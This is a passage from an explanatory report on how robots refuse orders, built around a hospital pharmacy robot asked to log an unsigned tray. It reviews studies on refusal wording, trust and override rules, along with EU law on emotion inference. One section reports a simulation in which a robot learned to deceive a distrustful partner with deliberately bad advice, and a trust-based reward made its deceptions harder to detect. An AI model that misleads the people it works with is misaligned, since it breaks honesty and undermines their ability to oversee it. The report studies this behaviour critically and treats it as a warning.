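3. If no meaning passes, it says why it can't carry out any of them.
4. If exactly one passes, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and carries it out.
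5. If several pass, it asks which of those the person meant.

Suppose Mira tells the pharmacy robot, "Record the adrenaline tray as signed", and trays 12 and 14 both hold adrenaline. If neither has a signature, the robot should say that it can't record either one, and why. If only tray 14 has a signature, Jackson's procedure would have the robot record tray 14. That could be the wrong tray, so the robot should ask Mira to confirm first, as Jackson suggests for settings where a wrong assumption would have serious consequences.

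To test the remedy, they showed 80 people a video in which someone alone in an office asks Pepper to steal "the cash box". Half the viewers saw Pepper ask whether the person meant the green box or the red one. The rest saw it say that it couldn't steal either because stealing was forbidden. Viewers who heard the refusal considered the theft less permissible, and the data were about 19 times more likely if the refusal had this effect than if it made no difference. These viewers also rated the robot as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate.

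Both groups heard the same order this time, so the robot's reply must account for the difference. The experiment can't show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it. The results may also make the question look more or less effective than it is, because the video ended before the robot could go on to refuse.

### Matching the tone to the order

A robot that refuses clearly can still be too harsh. Jackson, Wen and Williams, in *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), proposed that a refusal should threaten a person's face in proportion to the wrong they asked for. They showed 58 people videos of Pepper teaching two students to play the board game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either for a hint or to check whether there was money in the absent student's wallet.

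Pepper responded either with a disapproving question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Every participant saw all four combinations.

| Request | Disapproving question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint | About right | Much too harsh |
| Look in the wallet | Perhaps not harsh enough | About right |

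The only strong evidence in this table is that the rebuke was too harsh for the request for a hint, and only that combination clearly made the robot less likeable. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that robots should err on the side of gentleness. This is reasonable for a board game, but a hospital has more to lose from a refusal that Mira doesn't take seriously than from one she dislikes.

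The experiment also changed two things at once, because the gentle reply was indirect and the harsh one was direct. Mott and colleagues separated these by testing all four politeness strategies. In their 2024 laboratory study, 31 people from an engineering university played Riley, who is building a circuit with a teammate called Sam and a robot. While Sam was out of the room, Riley asked the robot for one of four things:

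- Sam's code for collecting payment
- a few minutes off their recorded time
- agreement that Sam was unqualified
- help with a harmless prank on Sam.

The robot, a Furhat with a projected face, had one reply for each strategy. Participants each experienced all 16 combinations of request and reply. They found the direct replies more effective and more appropriate than the indirect ones.

In the 2026 replication, Mott and colleagues showed 200 people online four of the combinations each, in videos of about ten seconds. The average ratings, from 1 to 7, were as follows:

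| Strategy | Likely to be effective | Appropriate | Harshness compared with the request (4 = about right, lower = too polite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald on record | 5.17 | 5.76 | 3.75 |
| Positive politeness | 4.63 | 5.24 | 3.39 |
| Negative politeness | 5.13 | 6.14 | 2.90 |
| Off record | 4.05 | 5.14 | 3.35 |

The two direct strategies seemed about equally effective, and people considered the formal one most appropriate. Some comments explain why the indirect replies did badly. One participant complained that the robot hadn't said yes or no, so a teammate couldn't tell which it meant. That is a serious fault in a pharmacy, where Mira needs to know at once whether the entry exists.

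Mott and colleagues recommend bounded proportionality, in which the robot replies more harshly to more severe requests but always uses direct language. Directness is much better supported than varying the harshness. If people wanted blunter replies to worse requests, the best-rated strategy should have changed with the request. The laboratory study found some sign of such a change, but the replication found evidence against it for effectiveness and was inconclusive for appropriateness. On average, people thought the replies to the request for Sam's payment code were too polite, but they didn't clearly find them less appropriate than the replies to the prank.

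The study also used only one reply for each strategy. The positive politeness reply called Riley "friend" and then sarcastically asked whether he was trying to get the team into trouble. A warm reply with a clear "no" might have done better, so the results are stronger evidence against the sarcastic reply than against friendliness in general.

The formal sentence in the table of strategies is a good choice for Mira's first order. It refuses clearly without accusing her, and people react badly to robots that blame them. If she knows that the label is empty and repeats the order, the robot can be blunter. One participant in the replication similarly suggested that a harsher reply would be justified if Riley had a history of such requests.

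### Which reason to give

Sometimes a robot has two good reasons to refuse. Suppose that when Mira gives her order, the log is offline and nobody has signed the label. "I can't, the log is down" would be true, but she might ask again when the log came back. "I can't, because nobody has signed the label" gives the reason that will still apply in an hour, though she may assume that the log is working.

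Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), asked 97 people which reasons for refusing they preferred. In their videos, someone tells a Nao robot to use a cup against a sleeping woman called Gabbie, by pushing, dropping or throwing it. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The contents determine how wrong the order is, and the movement determines how difficult it is for the robot, which gives nine combinations.

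Each participant saw three of the nine and chose among four refusals each time. Their 291 choices were:

| Reason in the refusal | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 |
| Moral reason and inability | 126 |
| Inability only | 13 |
| No reason | 20 |

People wanted the robot to give the moral reason in 89% of cases, and their preferences hardly changed with how wrong or difficult the order was. They were almost evenly divided on whether the robot should also mention its inability. Some felt that its skill at throwing shouldn't decide whether it throws coffee on someone. Others wanted a full explanation, or thought that people would be less likely to repeat an order if the robot said it couldn't carry it out.

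The experiment may underestimate the value of mentioning an inability, because the participants already knew what the robot could do. They also considered all the orders wrong to some degree, including the one to push an empty cup onto Gabbie. In the pharmacy, the robot should give the missing signature as its reason, and mention the outage only if Mira has other entries to make. It should not use a technical fault as a polite excuse, because that would hide the reason that matters.

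Moral reasons may also protect trust. Hanson and colleagues cite work by Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips on robots facing moral dilemmas. Robots that justified their choices by appealing to norms kept more trust and received less blame than robots that correctly explained what caused their behaviour but did not mention norms.

### Trust after a refusal

A good explanation may not help straight away. In the written scenarios described earlier, people trusted a robot more when it refused a risky order kindly than when it complied, but a single rating can't show how trust changes as the work continues. *When Robots Say No: Temporal Trust Recovery Through Explanation* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured trust repeatedly while 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate.

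Some fires needed both partners. Halfway through the game, which lasted about 20 minutes, the player called the robot to one of these fires and it declined. For 19 players it said only "I'm busy." The other 19 learned that it first had to help someone leave the building. In both cases the robot really was helping someone the player didn't know about, and it became available again after 30 seconds. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10:

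| | Before the refusal | Just after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups, and the explanation made little difference at first. By the end, players who had heard it trusted the robot almost as much as before, while the others had regained only about half of the trust they had lost. So the pharmacy shouldn't reject a wording because Mira is annoyed a minute after hearing it.

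A longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game gives weaker support. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. These falls are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the larger one was statistically significant. Players with more negative attitudes to robots tended to report less trust afterwards, so the same explanation may work better for some staff than for others.

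Unlike Mira, the player in the game had asked for something reasonable, and the robot was only putting a more urgent job first. An explanation could restore trust by showing that the robot had a good motive. When the robot refuses to falsify a record for Mira, the true explanation also implies that she asked for something wrong, and she may find that harder to forgive.

### Why the right tone is hard to calculate

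Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, show how much a robot would need to know to work out the right tone for itself. They begin with a deliberately simple model, in which the value of a reply is its moral benefit minus its social cost:

value = Σ (|S − Sᵢ| − |S − C|) − Σ (Iᵢ × F)

The sums cover everyone present, including the person who broke the norm. S is how serious the violation really is, Sᵢ is how serious person i thinks it is, and C is how serious the reply makes it sound. The moral benefit is therefore high if people underestimate how serious the violation is and the reply corrects them. F is how much the reply threatens the violator's face, and Iᵢ is how much the violator cares about looking good to person i.

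Suppose, with invented numbers, that the false entry has a severity of 8 but Mira thinks it is 3. A technician who may be standing nearby knows it is 8. Mira's own I is 1, and the technician's is 2 because she cares about his opinion.

| Reply | C | F | Value if Mira is alone | Value if the technician is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| Formal | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Hint | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −6.5 |

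The formal reply is the best of the three in both cases, and all three score higher in private. But if a second colleague like the technician is also present, even the formal reply scores −3. If saying nothing counts as 0, the robot should then stay silent, and everyone present might conclude that it approves.

Wen and Williams identify further problems with the model. Embarrassment probably doesn't grow steadily with audience size, since ten extra people matter more when there are two onlookers than when there are 102. Victims may benefit when someone speaks up for them, or may feel that the robot has made them look helpless. Onlookers who have broken the same norm may feel criticised too. Some embarrassment might help a person learn, but a robot that counted this as a benefit could start looking for chances to shame people in public.

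Gender may also affect how people view a refusal. *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) repeated the Battleship experiment with a Nao presented as either male or female. The results suggest that people may view a refusal more favourably if the robot seems male, if it is refusing a man, or if its gender matches that of the people involved. The researchers had expected people to view the robot less favourably when it refused a man. A hospital shouldn't respond by giving its robot a male voice, because that would exploit a stereotype about who may refuse.

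Participants in Mott and colleagues' replication wanted to know whether the robot had authority over its teammates and whether it would report them. The same sentence may sound much harsher from a robot that reports to Mira's manager. Of the 200 participants, 188 were from North America, so the preference for formal language may not hold elsewhere. Tom Williams worked on nearly all of these studies of politeness and moral influence, and other research groups have not confirmed most of the results yet. None of the studies followed people who work with the same robot for months.

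For a small number of foreseeable orders, the hospital can write the refusals in advance instead of using a formula. It can then ask the staff who will hear them whether they are clear and fair.

### Asking first without seeming willing

When the robot is unsure whether an order is harmful, asking is often the best choice, as in the earlier example with glare on the label. But some of these orders will turn out to be unethical, and Jackson's experiments suggest that the wrong kind of question could make them seem more acceptable.

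The harmful questions in those experiments were about how to carry out the order. In the pharmacy, the equivalent would be "What time should I enter for the signature?", which implies that the robot will make the false entry. The disapproving question in the Battleship study challenged the order itself, and people who heard it considered the requests no more permissible than did people who heard the rebuke. Jackson and colleagues think this is because neither reply implied that Pepper was willing to comply. They didn't include a neutral reply for comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

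But a disapproving question is unfair to someone who has probably done nothing wrong. If glare hides the label and Mira asks the robot to deliver the tray, "Are you sure you should be asking me that?" would insult her. A better reply is "I can take tray 12 if it's signed. Please turn the label towards the camera." This states the condition first, so it doesn't suggest that the robot would deliver an unsigned tray, and it doesn't accuse her. None of these experiments tested a request worded like this, but a hospital could test one fairly easily by asking staff afterwards what they thought the robot was willing to do.

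The false entry is different because the robot can see that the label is empty, and nothing Mira says will make the entry true. The robot should refuse before it asks anything: "I'm sorry, I can't record tray 12 as signed, because there's no signature on the label. Did you sign it before the label was replaced?" Her answer may explain what happened, and she can sign the new label, but she has no reason to think any answer would persuade the robot to make the entry while the label is empty.

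## Letting people overrule the robot and limiting what it infers

Mira may disagree with a refusal, and she may be right. An override is a person's decision, after a refusal, to make the robot carry out the order anyway. In their work on machines that refuse orders, Slavkovik and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible never to give people the last word, but that some refusals should stand:

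| Why the robot refuses | Can the user override it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No | There is no food in the house to make a sandwich |
| Danger to the user | Yes | A surgeon wants to use a risky approach |
| Danger to the surroundings, including other people | No | An industrial robot could injure workers nearby |
| Danger to the robot | In an emergency | A passenger wants a robot taxi to drive off-road, which would damage it |
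| The order is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes, if the user understands the breach and accepts liability | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital sooner |
| The order is inefficient | In an emergency | Another robot is due to clean the floor later |

They don't let users overrule the robot when others are in danger, because the people at risk can't consent. By that reasoning, they put the surgeon in the wrong row, since the patient bears the risk. The patient may have consented, but the surgeon's own willingness to take the risk isn't enough to justify overruling the robot.

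Mira's order to record tray 12 as signed fits two rows. If the robot refused only because the entry would be false, she could override it by saying that she understands the breach and accepts liability. But the order could also lead to a patient getting the wrong dose, and she couldn't override a refusal on that ground. Slavkovik and colleagues don't say what a robot should do when it has two grounds for refusing, but they have it check safety before norms, so this should count as a safety refusal and stand.

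If the robot's only relevant rule is never to record anything it believes to be false, it will mistakenly treat its refusal as an ethical one and let Mira override it. The hospital should therefore mark false log entries in advance as a danger to patients, and have the robot apply the strictest row whenever several fit.

Accepting liability would at best settle who is responsible for the harm. It wouldn't protect the patient, and pressing a button may not transfer the hospital's legal liability to Mira. The condition works better when an order breaks a norm without endangering anyone. For example, Mira could reasonably take responsibility for sending the robot down a corridor that is closed to robots during visiting hours.

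### Whether people should be able to overrule an ethical refusal

Briggs and colleagues argue that robots must be able to reject orders that violate norms, because the standards of an organisation or a society should come before one person's wishes. Slavkovik and colleagues also want robots to refuse such orders. But they regard even autonomous machines as tools that extend people's will, so they think a person who accepts the consequences should be able to make a machine violate a norm. Briggs and colleagues don't discuss who may overrule a refusal. But if the person who gave the order can always overrule it, the organisation's standards no longer come first.

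One argument for overrides is that refusals can be paternalistic. Slavkovik and colleagues mention a robot that won't fetch its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. The robot may be right about his health, but adults normally decide for themselves what to drink at home.

The robot may also be wrong. Briggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods for automated moral reasoning adapt poorly to context and can't always identify the exact reason for rejecting an order. Newer language models may reason better, but the robot-arm tests described earlier show that they can still misread what is in front of them. If nobody could overrule the pharmacy robot, a dirty camera could cause it to hold up every tray.

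The main argument against overrides is that the person giving the order may be the one who is wrong. If Mira mistakenly believes she signed tray 12, she will probably be just as confident when she overrides the refusal. If she is hiding a skipped check, she may accept liability because she expects nobody to notice. Slavkovik and colleagues admit that an operator might use an override to protect themselves while endangering others.

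Briggs and Scheutz's experiments on robot protests show that a refusal can be weak if people can override it by insisting. The robot obeyed after three repeated requests, and only about a third to a half of participants ended the task before it did. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiments tested people's reactions and not the robot's judgement. A hospital that used the same rule would let anyone override the robot by repeating an order, without showing authority or giving a reason.

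Who would bear the harm seems a better basis for the decision than whether the robot's objection is ethical. The pharmacy could set its rules as follows:

| Order the robot refuses | Who could be harmed | Who may override |
|---|---|---|
| Use a corridor closed to robots during visiting hours | Nobody, though visitors may be annoyed | Mira |
| Carry a load that may damage its motor | The hospital, as its owner | The equipment manager, or a senior nurse in an emergency |
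| Deliver unsigned adrenaline to a patient with a severe allergic reaction | The patient, whether the robot obeys or refuses | A second pharmacist or the doctor treating the patient |
| Record an unsigned tray as signed | Any patient whose nurse relies on the log | Nobody |

The adrenaline case shows that a complete ban on overriding refusals that protect others is too strict, because the robot's refusal endangers the patient it is meant to protect. Staff can also carry the tray themselves, so the hospital should make sure the robot never locks them out of it.

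### What an override needs

Slavkovik and colleagues would require a user who overrides the robot to show that they have the authority to do so and to consent to liability. In the pharmacy, the robot could ask for a badge and a code, since it might mistake someone else's voice for Mira's. Who has this authority should depend on the kind of refusal. When a patient could be harmed, the person who gave the order should not be the one who overrides the robot.

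Slavkovik and colleagues also want a dialogue when the robot refuses an order on ethical grounds. The robot would name the norm and the reason for it, and the user would contest the refusal. The robot must therefore represent its norms explicitly, as Briggs and colleagues recommend. If it can't say which norm the order violates, Mira can't show that she understands the breach.

Slavkovik and colleagues leave open what should end the dialogue. A robot that could keep arguing would in effect have a veto, so the hospital could allow one exchange and then let the authorised person decide. Unlike "Just do it", "The patient in bay 4 can't breathe" is a useful reason because the ward can confirm it.

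The robot should record the order, both sides' reasons, who overrode it and when, and what happened next. If staff keep overriding the same refusal, the hospital should check whether the rule or the camera is at fault.

Stopping the robot should be much easier than making it act. The current text of the Machinery Regulation (European Union, 2026) requires a machine's stop control to take priority over its start controls. Most machines also need an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The regulation also lets manufacturers restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator. A porter should therefore be able to stop the pharmacy robot without giving a reason, even though only named staff can make it go ahead after a refusal.

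### When a robot misleads its partner

Mira can't make an informed decision about whether to override the robot if it has misled her. A robot that models her beliefs is better able to mislead her, and it may learn to do so even if its designers had no malicious intent.

Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated the card game Cheat in *ToP-ToM*. An opponent lays cards face down and says what they are, and the robot advises its partner on whether to challenge the claim. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating, but the partner doesn't know that the robot knows. In the simulation, a partner who distrusts the robot tends to do the opposite of what it advises.

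The players are trying to get rid of their cards. One version of the robot learned from a reward based only on the cards:

reward = 0.1 × (change in opponent's cards) − 0.1 × (change in partner's cards)

This robot learned to use reverse psychology when its partner's trust was low, giving bad advice so that the partner would reject it and do the right thing. If the opponent was cheating, the robot advised against a challenge. The partner challenged anyway, and the revealed cards could then show that the advice was bad. If the opponent was honest, the robot advised a challenge. The partner didn't challenge, so the cards stayed face down and the partner never learned that the advice was bad.

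As a remedy, Yu and colleagues had the robot estimate its partner's trust as

T = successes / (successes + failures)

where the counts come from the robot's past advice. They added T to the reward only when it was below 0.5. For comparison, another version always included T.

| What the reward included | Deceptions the cards could expose | Deceptions that stayed hidden | Correct decisions when trust was low | Correct decisions overall |
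|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 3,484 | 454 | 73% | 74% |
| Cards and trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% | 68% |
| Cards, plus trust when it was low | 192 | 1,468 | 42% | 63% |

The remedy cut detectable deceptions by 94% but more than tripled those that stayed hidden. Overall, deceptions fell by 58%. Yu and colleagues consider this a good balance, and regard reverse psychology as the best policy when trust is low and the opponent is honest. A hospital should see this result as a warning, because the robot had learned to avoid getting caught.

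The remedy also made the team worse at the game. When trust was low, the partner made the correct decision less than 53% of the time, which was the rate with random advice. The remedy may not have protected trust very well either. If the overall percentages are weighted averages, trust was low in about 30% of decisions with the remedy, compared with roughly 12% when the reward always included trust.

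These results come entirely from simulated players, and the trick worked because the simulated partner did the opposite of what a distrusted robot advised. Real people might ignore the robot instead. But a pharmacy robot could have the same incentive. If Mira distrusts the robot and its reward depends only on getting checked trays to the wards on time, it might tell her that tray 12 needs no check, expecting her to check it.

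A designer should forbid false statements directly instead of rewarding the robot for being trusted. The robot already needs a record of what it believes and what it has told Mira, so an engineer can compare the two. The rule should also cover false promises. Briggs and colleagues warn against a robot that appears to accept an inappropriate order but never carries it out, partly because people may lose trust in the robot when they find out.

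People disagree about whether misleading a teammate can be acceptable. For their 2019 paper *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people to imagine a search for survivors after an earthquake. In one scenario, a team member falsely reports that an area is already clear to get a teammate to search elsewhere without a long discussion. Forty-nine participants imagined misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot.

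Most participants either accepted or rejected this "belief shaping", with few in between. Their answers didn't differ significantly between the three groups and changed little when they learned that the teammate would probably find out. They were more willing to accept a false but simple explanation for a complicated route. That support largely disappeared if the teammate would find out, except when the teammate was a robot. Across all the scenarios, participants were more comfortable with misleading a robot than a human.

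Nobody in the study was actually misled, and the questions presented each deception as helping the team, but the participants still didn't agree that it was acceptable. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff would consent. Chakraborti and Kambhampati also compare such lies to doctors hiding bad news from patients, a practice that both doctors and patients have become much less willing to support.

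A robot can influence Mira without saying anything false. In one of the study's scenarios, a robot blocks a teammate's path to make them take another route. A milder example is lining up the trays so that Mira's next action reveals her goal. The hospital should tell staff if the robot influences them in these ways.

### What the law allows a robot to infer at work

A robot that records Mira's beliefs also records where she was, what she looked at and what she missed. In the European Union, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines from that month, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes facial expressions, voice, typing patterns and body movements. In these settings, a robot may detect that Mira is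 smiling but may not infer from this that she is happy. It may also detect fatigue, which the law treats as a physical state.

The medical exception covers only therapeutic use of certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers only protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. General monitoring of stress or burnout doesn't qualify. An employer may measure stress or poor concentration if either creates a specific danger, for example around hazardous chemicals, but may not then use the data to assess performance. The employer must also consider whether a less intrusive method would work.

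The ban doesn't cover care robots that read patients' emotions, even if they sometimes read staff members' emotions too. The hospital still has to try to avoid this and make sure it doesn't disadvantage staff.

It is less clear whether the ban covers intentions. The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, but the ban itself mentions only emotions. In its guidelines, the Commission interprets the ban as covering both, and the law firm Freshfields describes the guidelines the same way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that intentions seem to be left out, although it notes that the Dutch data protection authority includes them. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which may have to settle the question.

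Neither the ban nor the definition mentions beliefs. These differences affect the methods a pharmacy robot could use:

| What the robot does | How the ban probably applies |
|---|---|
| Notes that Mira was at the counter when the technician replaced the label | Not covered, because it infers no emotion or intention |
| Tracks her gaze to find out whether she saw the empty box | Probably not covered. The Commission allows eye tracking in exams if it doesn't infer emotions |
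| Asks her whether she means to sign | Not covered if it uses only her words, and not her tone of voice |
| Infers from her steps that she means to leave | May be covered on the Commission's interpretation |
| Infers from her face or voice that she is annoyed | Covered, unless an exception applies |

The fourth row is a problem for inverse planning. The hospital could argue that a position on a map isn't biometric data, or that predicting whether Mira will sign protects patients. But the robot can often get the same information by asking her, so the hospital would find it harder to show that watching her is necessary. The last row also rules out most ways of building the mood-sensitive refusal threshold that Kuzmenko and Shvai simulated.

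The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, left the ban on inferring emotions unchanged but made it less clear how the ban applies to robots. Only a short list of the AI Act's articles now applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and the list omits the article containing the ban. Under a literal reading, this could exempt AI that serves as a safety component of a robot. A program that infers Mira's mood probably wouldn't count as a safety component, since its purpose isn't to prevent injuries and its failure wouldn't normally endanger anyone. The hospital should therefore assume the ban still applies.

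The main dates are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on inferring emotions at work |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses of AI listed in the AI Act, including emotion recognition that the ban permits |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for new AI safety requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

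A note from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms the January date. For about eighteen months after that, the Machinery Regulation may therefore apply to new robots without the additional requirements for high-risk AI. The regulation already requires manufacturers to take account of psychological stress from interacting with a machine, but that requirement appears in a section on moving parts, so it probably doesn't set a general limit on monitoring.

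Data protection law also applies. In 2022, Hungary's data protection regulator found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by using AI to analyse customers' and employees' emotions from their voices. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions and said that employees' interests needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position.

The robot needs a record of what Mira believes about tray 12 only until somebody has dealt with the tray. The hospital could delete that record soon afterwards, though it would have to keep the log of overrides for longer. Deleting the belief records would make it harder to learn how consistent or reliable Mira is, but the hospital could estimate consistency and reliability for the staff as a group. Mira should also be able to see and correct what the robot has recorded about her. If the robot assumes that she saw the technician replace the label,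 but her back was turned, she may be the only person who can point out the mistake.
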